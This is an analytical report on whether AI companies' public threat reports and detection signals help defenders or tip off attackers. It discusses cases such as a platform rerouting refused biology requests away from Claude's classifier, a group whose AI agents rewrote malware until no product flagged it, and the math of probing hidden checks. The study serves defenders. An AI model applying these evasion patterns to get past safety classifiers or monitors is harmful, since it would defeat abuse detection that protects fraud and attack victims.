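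A good account of an attacker's methods can save some of this work even without indicators. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* defends the publication of the GTG-1002 report because only AI companies have a good view of such misuse, but would have preferred that Anthropic match the group's methods to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. MITRE has since added the campaign to the catalogue, and defenders can use the entry to check whether they are prepared for similar methods. The entry closely follows Anthropic's own account, so it does not independently confirm that the campaign happened as described.

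### Linking cases: the A2Z operation

In 2024, OpenAI banned a group of accounts that wrote comments for fake personas on X and Facebook. Many comments praised Azerbaijan, but others covered subjects such as cryptocurrency and French politics, which suggested a business with several clients. OpenAI called the operation A2Z and identified about 150 social media accounts that matched it. These accounts stopped posting after the bans in early June. Some resumed in late August, and a few of their new posts appeared to come from an AI model, though not one of OpenAI's.

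In April 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned an operator who sold influence campaigns to clients in several countries. The operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, gave each a political persona and had Claude decide when each account should like, share or comment on a post. In October, OpenAI announced that the same actor was also behind A2Z. It credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" with making the connection possible. The match suggests that the actor used both companies' models, as Axios noted in *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

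OpenAI did not say which details led it to the match. Anthropic's public summary contains no domains or account names, although Anthropic also published a longer report on the case. A distinctive description may have been enough to suggest a match, which OpenAI could then have checked against its records of the banned accounts. The discovery might also explain the AI-written posts of August 2024, but neither company has said that Claude wrote them. OpenAI also did not report that the connection led it to any new accounts.

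Exact indicators played a clearer part in another OpenAI case, a Russian operation that the company calls Stop News. OpenAI began investigating after reading indicators in a 2024 threat report by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta could see the fake accounts on its own platforms, and OpenAI found the ChatGPT accounts used to write the operation's material. OpenAI then published four domains that the operation used.

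Companies can also make these connections privately. ADF Magazine quotes a platform that told OpenAI about a network aimed at several African countries. OpenAI then investigated and removed the network from its own service. Private sharing works when the platform knows whom to tell. In the A2Z case, OpenAI could recognise the actor from the public report, so Anthropic did not need to know that OpenAI had encountered the actor before.

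### Testing a company's claims

In the Stop News case, outsiders also corrected an AI company's assessment. OpenAI had rated the operation's impact as Category 3 on a six-level scale of how far such campaigns spread. It did so largely because several organisations, including a Welsh school and a Yorkshire church, appeared to have partnered with the operation's fake news sites. VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, and other researchers found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws to add material to the organisations' websites without their knowledge. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would now put the operation in Category 2.

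In June 2025, VIGINUM, Britain's Foreign Office and the European Union's diplomatic service published a joint technical report. EEAS's *African initiative* (2025) describes the report as exposing the activities of the Russian news agency African Initiative. OpenAI made outside checks easier by publishing domains and describing the supposed partners, but Meta had already reported the operation, so those checks could have started from Meta's report instead.

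Publishing a name can be enough for others to start checking a campaign. Vanguard's *AI ‘expert’ exposed* covers a Russian campaign that OpenAI uncovered and analysts at Code for Africa, a data journalism group, then verified. The campaign had placed articles in African media credited to an invented expert, "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose name anyone could search for. Similarly, after OpenAI accused the International Burke Institute of being part of a Russian operation, UNICEF denied being one of its partners. CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings without addressing UNICEF's denial.

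These checks work because influence operations publish their material. Outsiders can confirm that an article exists, that its named author is fictitious, or that a claimed partnership is false. They usually can't confirm that ChatGPT wrote the article, because the evidence is in OpenAI's records.

Espionage leaves much less for the public to examine. In SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, a column from the day after the GTG-1002 report, the security consultant Mike Bell lists what would strengthen confidence in the report: technical indicators, victim statements, government confirmation, independent analysis and more detail on how Anthropic detected the campaign. Only the last would require Anthropic to say more about its detection methods. A victim could confirm a break-in, for example, without knowing which classifier flagged the attacker's account.

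Anthropic gave reporters some of its evidence for blaming China. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-backed hackers, and that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Outsiders can judge whether these clues are persuasive, but they can't verify the server overlap without the addresses. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

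### Informing policy

OpenAI says it publishes its findings partly to help governments, civil society and the public recognise and disrupt foreign influence campaigns. Legislators need to know how common a kind of misuse is, how much harm it does and how much AI contributes to it. A company can explain all of this without publishing indicators such as lists of IP addresses, which legislators have little use for.

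If nobody else can check the explanation, though, the debate can shift to the company's motives. When the US senator Chris Murphy responded with alarm to the GTG-1002 report, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". According to The Stack, LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. LeCun worked for a competitor, but Murphy could not have refuted him with the evidence Anthropic had published.

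Governments with their own evidence are in a stronger position. In July 2025, Britain sanctioned African Initiative and several of its leaders, as reported in The Standard's *UK deals blow to Russia's disinformation push in Africa*. The publication of the joint technical report a month earlier may not have influenced the decision, because Britain's Foreign Office had helped produce the report and already knew its contents. People outside government gained most from its publication, because they could now examine some of the evidence against the agency.

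## Do attackers change their behaviour once indicators are published?

Attackers can read threat reports, and if they abandon a server or change a method as soon as a company describes it, defenders have less time to use the information. Researchers have tested this for IP addresses and domains, and found that attackers had usually stopped using them before publication. There seems to be no comparable study of the detection signals that AI companies use on their own services.

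### Three causes of decay

Indicators and signals often go out of date even when nobody publishes them, because attackers move on for other reasons. A campaign ends, a server rental expires or a tool becomes outdated. For example, the avian influenza researcher in Anthropic's September report switched from Claude Sonnet 4 to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic retired the older model. A signal tied to Sonnet 4 would have stopped matching that researcher before anyone had banned the account or written about it.

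Attackers also react to being blocked. When a firewall drops their traffic, a hosting company shuts down their server or an AI company bans their account, they can tell that something gave them away, and they may change their behaviour without having read any published indicators.

Finally, they may react to publication. They find their own server or habit in a report and stop using it.

A change in attackers' behaviour counts against publishing only if publication caused it. If a group was about to drop a server anyway, the server's address would soon have been useless even if kept secret. If the group drops the server because defenders blocked it, publishing the indicator worked as intended. A reaction to publication hurts defenders when it comes before they can use the information, or when the company was still relying on the same feature to find other people.

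Timing helps separate the causes, because a change that came before a report can't be a reaction to it. Changes that come afterwards are harder to explain, because companies usually ban the accounts and warn their partners before they publish. Comparing activity before and after publication can also mislead if activity was already falling. Suppose a group starts with 100 servers and retires ten a week for its own reasons, and a company publishes the full list after five weeks. The group's average would fall from 80 servers in the five weeks before publication to 30 in the five weeks after, even though publication had no effect.

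### A year of government network records

*Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2025) tests the claim by American officials that exposing hackers' servers and tools "imposes cost" on them, because they have to spend time and money on new ones. If the claim is right, attackers should abandon a resource once someone publishes it. The researchers, at Delft University of Technology, first hoped to use indicators released by US Cyber Command, but there were too few, so they used the feeds that two leading threat intelligence companies sell to their customers.

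A partner organisation compared the feeds with records from several government networks, covering 356 days from September 2023 to September 2024. The records included details such as which addresses a network had exchanged traffic with, but not the contents of the traffic. Because the organisation kept the records for a year, it could search those from the weeks before anyone published an indicator. It found 1.04 billion matches, which the researchers call sightings.

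To reduce false alarms, Bouwman and colleagues kept only indicators that the companies had labelled malicious with high confidence, and they removed 194 that belonged to harmless internet scanners. For their main results, they counted only sightings within 50 days before or after publication. They repeated the analysis with windows of 10, 100 and 150 days.

With the 50-day window, 248,261 indicators had at least one sighting. For 81% of them, every sighting came before publication. Only 1.2% appeared for the first time afterwards. The timing varied by type:

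| Indicators | Number seen | Median first sighting | Median last sighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | 246,275 | 34 days before publication | 27 days before |
| All domains | 1,034 | 33 days before | 19 days before |
| Established domains | 29 | 26 days before | 14 days before |
| Newly registered domains | 92 | 38 days before | 28 days after |
| Linked to financial crime | 516 | 16 days before | 12 days before |
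| Linked to espionage | 16 | 48 days before | 28 days before |

IP addresses make up 99% of the indicators, so the 81% figure mostly describes IP addresses, which sit near the bottom of the Pyramid of Pain. The result was very different for new domains, which Bouwman and colleagues defined as those registered less than 50 days before publication and not among the million most popular sites. They expected this group to contain fewer false alarms than the rest. It had only 92 domains, but half were still active four weeks after publication, which suggests that many attackers either did not know about the listing or did not care.

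The researchers also estimated that an indicator had about a 21% chance of being sighted on an average day before publication, compared with about 5% afterwards. Most of that gap disappeared when they compared each indicator only with itself and adjusted for the calendar date. The remaining fall was 3.2 percentage points, in a model that explained about 8% of the variation in daily sightings.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The fall was 10.3 points with a 10-day window, 15.4 with a 100-day window and 9.6 with a 150-day window. Even the smallest fall may not have been caused by publication. Sightings peaked about 30 days earlier and were already declining when the indicators were published, like the servers in the invented example. Bouwman and colleagues acknowledge that publication may only have coincided with this decline. Adjusting for the calendar date doesn't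 solve the problem, because the indicators were published on different dates and each aged on its own schedule.

### What the 81% leaves open

Bouwman and colleagues could not check whether individual sightings were real attacks, but they argue that false alarms would be spread evenly around the publication date, so the pattern must come from real attacks. This is plausible but not certain, since false alarms would also cluster before publication if a company listed an address because of a burst of suspicious but harmless traffic.

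The researchers also inferred that attackers had abandoned a resource when it disappeared from these government networks, but the attackers might still have been using it against a bank or a hospital. Nearly all the results come from one of the two companies, whose feed had 12 million indicators. The other company's feed had 224 million, but only 893 of them had sightings in the main window. Most of that feed consisted of file hashes, which network monitoring rarely detects because encryption hides the files in transit.

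The biggest problem in applying the study to threat reports is that it counts an indicator as published on the day a company added it to a feed for paying customers. Attackers may never see such a feed, but anyone can read a report on OpenAI's or Anthropic's website, so attackers might react more strongly to a public report.

Some of the indicators had been public before they reached the feed. The main supplier told its customers when an address had already appeared on open blocklists, typically about 30 days before it reached the feed, which is roughly when activity peaked. Some attackers may therefore have left because they saw their addresses on a public list, or because defenders using the list had blocked them. Bouwman and colleagues mention the blocklists to explain the supplier's delay, but do not test whether attackers reacted to them. The 81% figure shows that most attackers were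 not reacting to the paid feeds, but not that they moved on for their own reasons.

Attackers may also abandon addresses early because they expect to be exposed. Bouwman and colleagues compare this to email spam, where spammers learned to change servers constantly after years of blocklisting. An earlier study found that spammers used 66% of their IP addresses for only one day. On this view, publication in general makes attackers' work harder, even though publishing any particular address changes little. A company deciding whether to publish an address can still assume that the attacker will probably abandon it soon.

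Some of the evidence conflicts. In a 2023 study of how long indicators stay useful, Tostes and colleagues found that only 10% of the indicators they studied had any sightings before publication. Bouwman and colleagues could not explain why their results differed, because the earlier study includes little detail about the records it used.

### Public reports on state-linked groups

A second study avoids the problem of paid feeds. In *From Concealment to Exposure*, Avgetidis, Faulkenberry and colleagues collected 31,398 domains from 2,188 public reports on skilled hacking groups, many of them linked to governments. They used historical records from the domain name system, which translates names into IP addresses, to see which addresses each domain had pointed to. The records covered 405 groups and more than a decade.

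The difficulty was working out which addresses the attackers had used. A domain may have had earlier owners, or may have pointed to a placeholder page before an attack and to a security company's server after a takedown. One domain from the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in a widely used software product, had pointed to 20 addresses, only one of which was used in the attack. Avgetidis and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out the addresses attackers had used, and it agreed with a senior analyst's labels 91% of the time.

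They found that attackers set up their addresses an average of 317 days before the first public report. By the time the report came out, 73.6% of the addresses no longer matched their domains. This evidence from public reports supports the Delft finding, although a domain that no longer matches one address may still be active at another.

The study is better evidence of what attackers did before a report than after it. The classifier took into account the time between an address's appearance and the domain's exposure, and the analysts who labelled the training data considered addresses first seen before exposure more likely to belong to the attackers. The method may therefore miss new servers that a group adopted in response to a report.

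Avgetidis and colleagues also left out 1,497 domains whose addresses changed unusually often. About 83% of these belonged to Gamaredon, a group known to keep using its domains long after reports expose them. Leaving them out probably makes attackers look quicker to abandon exposed domains than they are.

Most of the addresses in either study would have been of little use for blocking attacks even if the publisher had kept them secret until publication. Avgetidis and colleagues recommend keeping network logs for at least 19 to 25 months so that defenders can use such addresses to find old break-ins.

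### What exposed groups did next

Neither study looks at how attackers responded to particular reports. The best-known early case is encouraging for publishers. In 2013 Mandiant exposed the Chinese group APT1 in the report that prompted Bianco to devise his pyramid. The group shut down immediately, and its control servers became inactive.

Later groups mostly carried on after being exposed. Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies* describes a 2019 review of such groups by the defence company BAE Systems. An Iranian group that BAE calls Operation Cleaver disappeared after a report in late 2014. BAE's leading theory is that its members reorganised for nearly a year and returned in autumn 2015 as a group known as OilRig, but nobody has confirmed this.

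In 2017, researchers exposed attacks by the Chinese group APT10 on companies that manage other firms' computer systems. The group kept operating, but it gave up some of its tools and began using separate tools and servers for different campaigns and targets. Investigators then found it harder to map the group's operations as a whole. This is more serious than losing a few addresses, because a link between campaigns can lead investigators to victims they did not know about.

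The review can't show that publication caused these changes, because investigators were often removing a group from victims' networks at the same time as they exposed it, and the reports drew political attention as well as revealing indicators. Saher Naumaan, an analyst at BAE, told Dark Reading that groups no longer need to disappear because governments now accept this kind of espionage as normal. BAE also thought that other groups had learned techniques from published reports, but found this difficult to prove in any particular case.

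*Contagious Interview*, by Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion, describes a rare case in which researchers could watch attackers read about themselves. The attackers were North Korean operators who pose as recruiters, mainly to people who work in cryptocurrency, and trick applicants into installing malware during a fake skills test. On 11 March 2025, Validin, a service for investigating internet infrastructure, published a post about Lazarus, the umbrella name for a set of related North Korean groups. The following evening, the operators opened nine Validin accounts within about 15 minutes. Validin blocked the accounts, but later left one new account open to see what the operators were looking for.

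The operators mostly searched for entries in a public list of Lazarus indicators on GitHub, sometimes less than an hour after the entries appeared. They did not look up any of the indicators in Validin's post. Their first search was for "TalentCheck", which was the title of several of their fake recruitment sites and had been added to the list the day before. When one operator looked up a suspicious domain, four others opened the same page within two minutes, apparently through a link on Slack.

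The operators therefore knew a good deal about what gave their sites away, yet Milenkoski and colleagues saw them make only occasional, minor changes to hide those features. They responded much more to takedowns than to published reports, and quickly set up new servers when hosting companies took theirs down.

Milenkoski and colleagues suggest that replacing lost servers, rather than redesigning all the others, may have been a sensible choice. The scheme reached at least 230 people between January and March 2025, and replacement was probably cheaper. Teams may also have been competing to meet revenue targets, which would have given them little reason to help each other hide.

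The operators used Validin to check new infrastructure before they acquired it, probably to avoid anything defenders had already flagged. Public indicators may therefore have made it harder for them to find unflagged replacements, an effect that a count of abandoned servers would not measure.

### Attackers on AI services

People who run accounts on an online service also react quickly to blocks. After the first wave of sign-ups, Validin stopped accepting Gmail addresses. In April, one of the North Korean operators tried to register with a Gmail address and failed. Less than three minutes later, the operator registered from the same IP address with a different kind of email. The operator had learned enough from the failed attempt to get around the block without a published account of Validin's rules.

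Several of Anthropic's cases follow the same pattern. In May 2026, Anthropic banned accounts linked to a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic did not publish the case until September, so the operator can't have been reacting to the threat report.

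The platform also became harder to detect. Anthropic had found it because a classifier blocked a request about chikungunya. After the ban, the developer changed the service to send biology requests to other companies' models that were less likely to refuse. Before a new version went live, an automated test submitted requests that Claude normally rejects, and the version failed if any reached Claude. Blocking therefore caused the signal to decay. The classifier could still recognise dangerous requests, but it would receive fewer of them from this platform.

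Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies in the distillation cases, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose these because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Alibaba's switch to a second pool of accounts was a reaction to a ban.

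A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 had automated its response to detection. When security products recognised its malware, AI agents rewrote the code until no product flagged it, then placed the new version on disposable servers for victims' machines to download. The human operators stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

GTG-20006 could tell from security products when its malware had been detected, so it did not need to read a threat report. If a company had published a file's hash, those products might have detected the file sooner, and the agents would then have started rebuilding it sooner. But the hash would first have helped to stop the old version. Withholding it would only have delayed the rebuild until the products detected the file some other way.

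Some of the group's malware was also designed to stop infected machines from receiving security updates, so new detection rules based on published indicators would not reach them. Anthropic argues that capable attackers could now evade detections faster than defenders write them, "at least in theory". It doesn't report how long the agents took to rebuild a tool, so it is unclear how close GTG-20006 came to doing this.

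The evidence that attackers react to public information is thinner. In October 2025, OpenAI described scammers, probably in Cambodia, who had told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes. People had been discussing em dashes online for months as a possible sign of AI writing. OpenAI thought the scammers might be responding to that discussion or to earlier action against them.

The em-dash case is probably a reaction to something public, but it is little evidence of how much harm threat reports do, because the public discussion of em dashes was general and did not come from an AI company describing its detection methods. The scammers may also have been trying to fool their victims, who could see the dashes, rather than OpenAI, which doesn't need punctuation to tell that ChatGPT wrote something. The request to remove the dashes gave OpenAI another clue, although a weak one because many honest customers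 ask for the same thing.

The Russian operation Stop News comes closer to an example of attackers reacting to a threat report. In 2024, OpenAI banned it and published a report noting its unusually heavy use of AI-generated images. When the operators returned, they asked ChatGPT for far fewer images. The French agency VIGINUM also observed that the operation's use of such images had "fallen drastically" after Meta and OpenAI published their reports.

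The operators may have concluded from the reports that their images made them identifiable. But they had also lost their accounts and were experimenting with short videos, apparently made with other companies' tools. They kept using websites that posed as the same news outlets OpenAI had already exposed. If they had mainly been worried about what the reports revealed, they would presumably have changed those names first.

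### Detection signals are harder to measure

The two large studies suggest that a company usually loses little by publishing an old IP address. The same may not be true of a detection signal. Attackers can look up their own addresses in public lists, but they may not learn which feature of their accounts led to a ban unless the company publishes it.

However, attackers who know what gives them away don't always change it. The North Korean recruiters found it easier to replace their servers, and a reseller with thousands of cheap AI accounts might likewise buy new accounts and keep its old habits. In such cases, a published signal could still work. Publishing is riskier with a group like GTG-20006, whose agents could probably alter a pattern in its accounts as easily as they rebuild its malware.

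AI companies could use their own records to test whether attackers react to publication. For each signal, a company could track the share of newly discovered abusive accounts that match it each week, and note when it first banned someone, warned partners and published the signal. If the share falls after the bans but before the report, attackers are probably reacting to being blocked. If it stays steady for months and falls only after the report, publication is the more likely cause.

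The company would need a way to find abusive accounts that no longer match the signal, such as tips from victims or a separate detection method. It would also need to compare signals it published with similar ones it kept back, ideally choosing at random which to publish. Bouwman and colleagues point out that such an experiment with indicators would be ethically difficult because it would mean withholding information that might protect a victim. The objection is weaker for detection signals, since AI companies already keep most of them private. Neither OpenAI's October 2025 report nor Anthropic's September 2026 report gives figures of this kind.

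## When does keeping a detection method secret protect it?

AI companies keep most of their detection signals secret, as banks do with many of their fraud rules. Security engineers distrust any defence that works only as long as attackers don't understand it. They call this "security through obscurity", usually as a criticism. But their distrust comes largely from experience with encryption and software, and detection differs from both in ways that can make secrecy a reasonable choice.

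### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned its design. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as "The enemy knows the system being used". *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the modern case for openness back to Kerckhoffs's principle.

Modern ciphers follow the principle by keeping secret only the key, which is a long random number. Anyone can read how the RSA cipher works, but only Bob has the key that decrypts Bob's messages. The law professor Peter Swire illustrates this in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) with a toy cipher that replaces letters with numbers, where the key is the number that stands for A. An eavesdropper could try all 26 keys in a few minutes, but no computer could try every possible value of a real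 key.

A key is small, random and easy to replace. If Bob leaves a copy on his desk, he can generate a new one without changing the cipher, and whoever finds the old one can't read Alice's messages because her key is different. With a well-designed cipher, an eavesdropper learns almost nothing from a wrong guess, since a nearly correct key produces gibberish just as any other wrong key does.

### What could serve as the key in a detection system?

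A detection system has secrets too, but they are harder to replace or easier to guess than a key.

Features are the hardest to replace. For example, fraudulent accounts may tend to pay with cards from the same few issuers because of where fraudsters buy their cards, and the company can't create a new pattern like that on demand. The feature is also the same for every account, so an attacker who learns it can use that knowledge on all of them. Someone who sells fraudulent accounts may guess it without help.

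A company can change a classifier's weights, the numbers it learns in training, by training it again. After workshops with ten people from the media, technology companies and civil society, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) concluded in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that an attacker has much more work to do if a researcher publishes the design of a tool for detecting AI-generated video but withholds its trained weights. Only a well-equipped attacker could train a copy. However, a video that fools the copy is much more likely to fool the original, even though the two make slightly different mistakes. New weights therefore protect a detector less completely than a new key protects a cipher.

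A threshold is easy to change, but attackers can easily find it by testing. Suppose a company bans accounts that send more than a certain number of requests a day, somewhere between 1 and 1,000. If an attacker finds out immediately whether each test account survived, each test can halve the range, and about ten tests are enough to find the limit. An attacker can also stay well below any plausible limit. The company can't lower the threshold very far in response, because that would ban more honest customers.

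The timing of reviews comes closest to a key because a company can make it random. If the company picks 5% of accounts at random each day to review, an account that operates for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one review. This holds even if the company publishes the policy, since nobody can predict which accounts it will pick. But a service with ten million accounts would have to review 500,000 a day, and the reviewers would still need some way to recognise misuse.

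Secret details can also supplement defences that don't depend on secrecy. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) gives the example of banknotes. Everyone knows that notes contain hidden marks for detecting forgeries, but only the issuers know what all the marks are. A forger who learned them would still have trouble getting the paper, because its makers sell each currency's paper to only a few customers.

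### Swire's model

Swire, formerly the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, wanted to explain why armies hide their defences while many software engineers publish theirs. He compared a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves, and asked what determines how long it will keep catching trespassers. He identified several variables that can also be applied to an AI service with millions of accounts.

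Secrecy can't make a weak detection method work. Leibowicz and colleagues report that in a Facebook-funded contest to detect AI-generated videos, the best entry was only about 65% accurate on real users' videos, when a coin toss would have scored 50%. Nobody had made those videos to evade the detectors. An AI company should therefore check that a signal separates abusive accounts from honest ones before trying to keep it secret.

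A hidden defence works best against the first attack and less well as attacks are repeated. Swire argued that computer defences usually face repeated attacks that take little effort, and noted that the US military was then reporting more than 10,000 a month against its systems. AI services are in a similar position because attackers can open thousands of accounts and hide their tests among honest customers' requests, which makes any secret harder to keep.

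Swire thought surveillance should usually stay secret, even where firewalls and software should be open, because attackers may learn little about it from each attack. Someone who falls into a pit knows where it is, but a burglar may never notice a hidden camera. A detection signal is similarly hidden while in use, and the company gives something away only when it acts on what it detects. Swire points out that if the owner publishes a photograph of a break-in, burglars may work out the camera's position from the angle. A ban can give the same kind of clue, and a detailed threat report can give a better one.

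Governments have worked hard to avoid giving such clues. In the First World War, British intelligence decoded the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Britain wanted the Americans to know about the offer without Germany learning that the British had broken the code, so it made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government.

Secrecy protects a detection method less when attackers share what they learn. Swire compared hackers to video game players who post instructions online for beating a level, but the security experts he interviewed told him knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers followed step-by-step scripts and didn't know what to do when a step failed. Secrecy works better against such people, but resellers of AI accounts reduce this advantage. A reseller who learns how to avoid detection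 can supply working accounts to customers who don't understand it.

Attackers gain less from learning a detection method if the defender can change it often. Swire recommended random changes where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, but noted that makers of packaged software had to get every change to millions of users. An AI company can change its detection on its own servers without telling anyone. The difficulty is finding another signal that works and checking that it doesn't flag too many honest customers.

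Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises how Swire expanded the model in 2004 to account for how much disclosure helps defenders as well as attackers. The case for openness is strongest when disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers very little, as with an old server address that victims can look for in their records. The military case for secrecy is strongest in the reverse case. For example, a quirk of one company's sign-up page may help that company find fraudsters but be useless to anyone else. A signal that would work at several AI companies falls between these cases, because disclosure could help both sides a lot.

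### Two objections to the model

Adam Shostack, a security engineer, thought that Swire had underestimated how hard it is to tell what attackers learn. In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), he warned that defenders who underestimate what attackers know will make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers will need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed in a comment that attackers' learning was often hard to estimate, but still considered surveillance the one clear case for secrecy. An AI company has the same problem, because it can't see what the owners of banned accounts conclude from the bans.

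Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, objected on the Full Disclosure mailing list that Swire used the word "attack" for two different activities. Someone looking for flaws in a program can usually run a private copy as many times as they like, so hidden traps in the program are little use against them. The objection is much weaker for a detector that runs only on an AI company's servers, because attackers have to test it by using the service, and every test gives the company a chance to notice them. Aitel mentioned web applications as an exception, because researchers often have to study them on someone else's machines.

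### The arithmetic of probing

A hidden detector lasts longer under probing when an attacker needs more attempts to get past it. Leibowicz and colleagues consider an attacker who submits slightly altered versions of a fake video until one gets through. They calculate that a detector with 99.9% accuracy will fail after an average of 1,000 versions.

This assumes that each version has a 0.1% chance of passing, regardless of whether the others passed. The average number of attempts needed is 1 divided by that chance, or 1,000, but half of attackers would succeed within 693 attempts, and one in 20 within 52.

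The 0.1% has to be the share of fake videos that the detector misses, not its overall error rate. If one video in 1,000 is fake, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, but the first fake will pass. To estimate how long a signal will last, an AI company therefore needs to know how often the signal misses abusive accounts, rather than its overall accuracy.

Attempts may also not be independent. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that the many attempts in an automated attack on one target usually all fail or all succeed, because they use the same technique. A scammer could reword a message 1,000 times and still be caught if the company found the account through its payment card. The 0.1% could even be an average over very different attackers. If the detector always missed one attacker in 1,000 and always caught the rest, extra attempts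 would not help any of them.

Suppose a company uses three independent hidden checks, and a random variation has a 10% chance of passing each one. The chance of passing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so an attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can learn more from each failure needs far fewer.

The attacker may instead be able to tell which check failed, and keep whatever worked against the others. Lohn gives the average number of failures for this kind of attacker as n(1 − p)/p, where n is the number of checks and p is the chance of beating each one. With three checks and a 0.1 chance of beating each, that is 3 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 27 failures. The checks are as strong as before, but the attacker gets through after an average of 27 failures instead of 999 because each failure shows which check stopped the attempt.

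Each failure may also expose the attacker. If the company has a 5% chance of discovering the whole operation after each failure, the attacker who learns will get through undiscovered about 33% of the time, compared with 2% for the attacker who doesn't. Companies can therefore gain a lot by watching for probing as well as by making it less informative.

Large services also have to plan for lucky attackers, whose chances Lohn underestimates. In one of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences. Each defence takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of discovery. Lohn puts the chance of at least one success below 5%, but the formula assumes that every attacker needs exactly the average number of attempts. If each attempt is a random trial, the number varies, and the chance is about 99%. Lohn's conclusion that extra defences help enormously still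 holds, because doubling them to 30 reduces the chance to about 0.02%.

### What bans and refusals reveal

An attacker on an AI service learns mainly from how the company responds. Leibowicz and colleagues rank responses to fake videos by how much they reveal, and the ranking applies fairly well to accounts on AI services. The examples in the right-hand column are an analogy.

| Response | Strength of the clue | Equivalent on an AI service |
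|---|---|---|
| Immediate action on a particular item | Strongest | Blocking a prompt within seconds |
| Delayed action that identifies the item | Strong | A later warning about a particular conversation |
| Delayed action against a user, with no item identified | Weak | A ban days later for a general breach of the rules |
| Totals only | None | A quarterly count of banned accounts |

An immediate block gives an attacker a quick, easy way to test what gets detected. The Russian group GTG-20006 relied on such tests to rework its malware. Explaining the block reveals even more, but Leibowicz and colleagues point out that people may trust an unexplained decision less. An honest customer who receives only a vague notice also has little information to use in an appeal.

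Delaying bans slows an attacker's testing. Suppose an attacker has 20 accounts at a time, replaces any that are banned and wants to test 1,000 variations. If each result takes a minute, the tests take 50 minutes. If the company bans accounts only once a week, the tests take 50 weeks. The attacker could speed this up by buying more accounts, but that costs money and gives the company more chances to link them.

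Banning accounts in batches also makes it harder for an attacker to tell what caused each ban. If 50 accounts with different prompts, cards and addresses disappear on the same day, any of those features could have led to their detection. But the attacker can still compare groups of accounts. If one batch of bans removes 90 of 100 accounts with a feature and only 10 of 100 without it, the feature probably matters. The company could make this comparison less informative by leaving some of the accounts open, but it would then knowingly allow abuse to continue.

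Delay also harms victims. The dating-app studio reached tens of thousands of people in two weeks, so waiting that long to protect a signal could expose a similar number to fraud. A company can't reasonably wait to block dangerous biology requests either, but it could block them immediately with a classifier that attackers already know about and use its more secret signals later to look for connected accounts. Leibowicz and colleagues similarly recommend using the best detectors sparingly, because every use makes them less likely to work against skilled attackers in future.

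### The case for openness

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object to making secrecy the main protection, because this gives its owners false confidence and keeps out people who could have found its flaws. They also argue that when people can't realistically avoid a technology, they need some public way to judge whether it deserves their trust. This matters for AI detection because a mistaken ban can cut someone off from a service they need for work.

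Openness doesn't guarantee scrutiny, however. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's point that open software is safer only if people study the code and developers fix the flaws quickly. Similarly, outsiders might not examine a published detection method, or the company might not act on their findings.

Kohnfelder and Shostack want companies to publish threat models, which set out what could go wrong with a product and what its makers have done about it. They expect critics to call such a document a roadmap for attackers. They reply that if publication would help attackers, the product probably has a real weakness that its makers should fix. They also cite Stuxnet, the malware that reached Iran's Natanz nuclear facility despite the secrecy around the site, as evidence that determined attackers make their own roadmaps.

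That reply works better for software flaws than for detection signals. A developer can often fix a flaw and then describe it safely. But a signal may depend on an association, such as the one between fraudulent accounts and certain card issuers, that fraudsters can break once they know about it. The company may have no corrected version to publish. Natanz shows only that secrecy can fail against a very capable attacker. The secrecy may still have slowed that attack or stopped weaker attackers.

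Kohnfelder and Shostack allow companies to remove sensitive details. They give the sample wording "Our trade secret X defends against Y", which would tell customers that a protection exists without explaining it. An AI company could similarly publish the kinds of misuse it looks for, the broad types of data it uses, how people review its decisions and how often those decisions are wrong. None of this requires it to publish a threshold or name a feature. Kohnfelder and Shostack list companies and projects that have published threat models. They also report good experiences of their own, but they don't measure whether publication led to more or fewer attacks.

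The evidence for secrecy is no stronger. Leibowicz and colleagues write that fraud prevention "often relies on a period of obscurity to succeed", but they give no figures for how long that period lasts or how much fraud it prevents. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, cite Reddit, which had made its code public but kept one part of its voting system secret so that spambots could not exploit it. The example shows that even a company committed to openness thought secrecy was worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether the secrecy worked.

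### What public detection rules show

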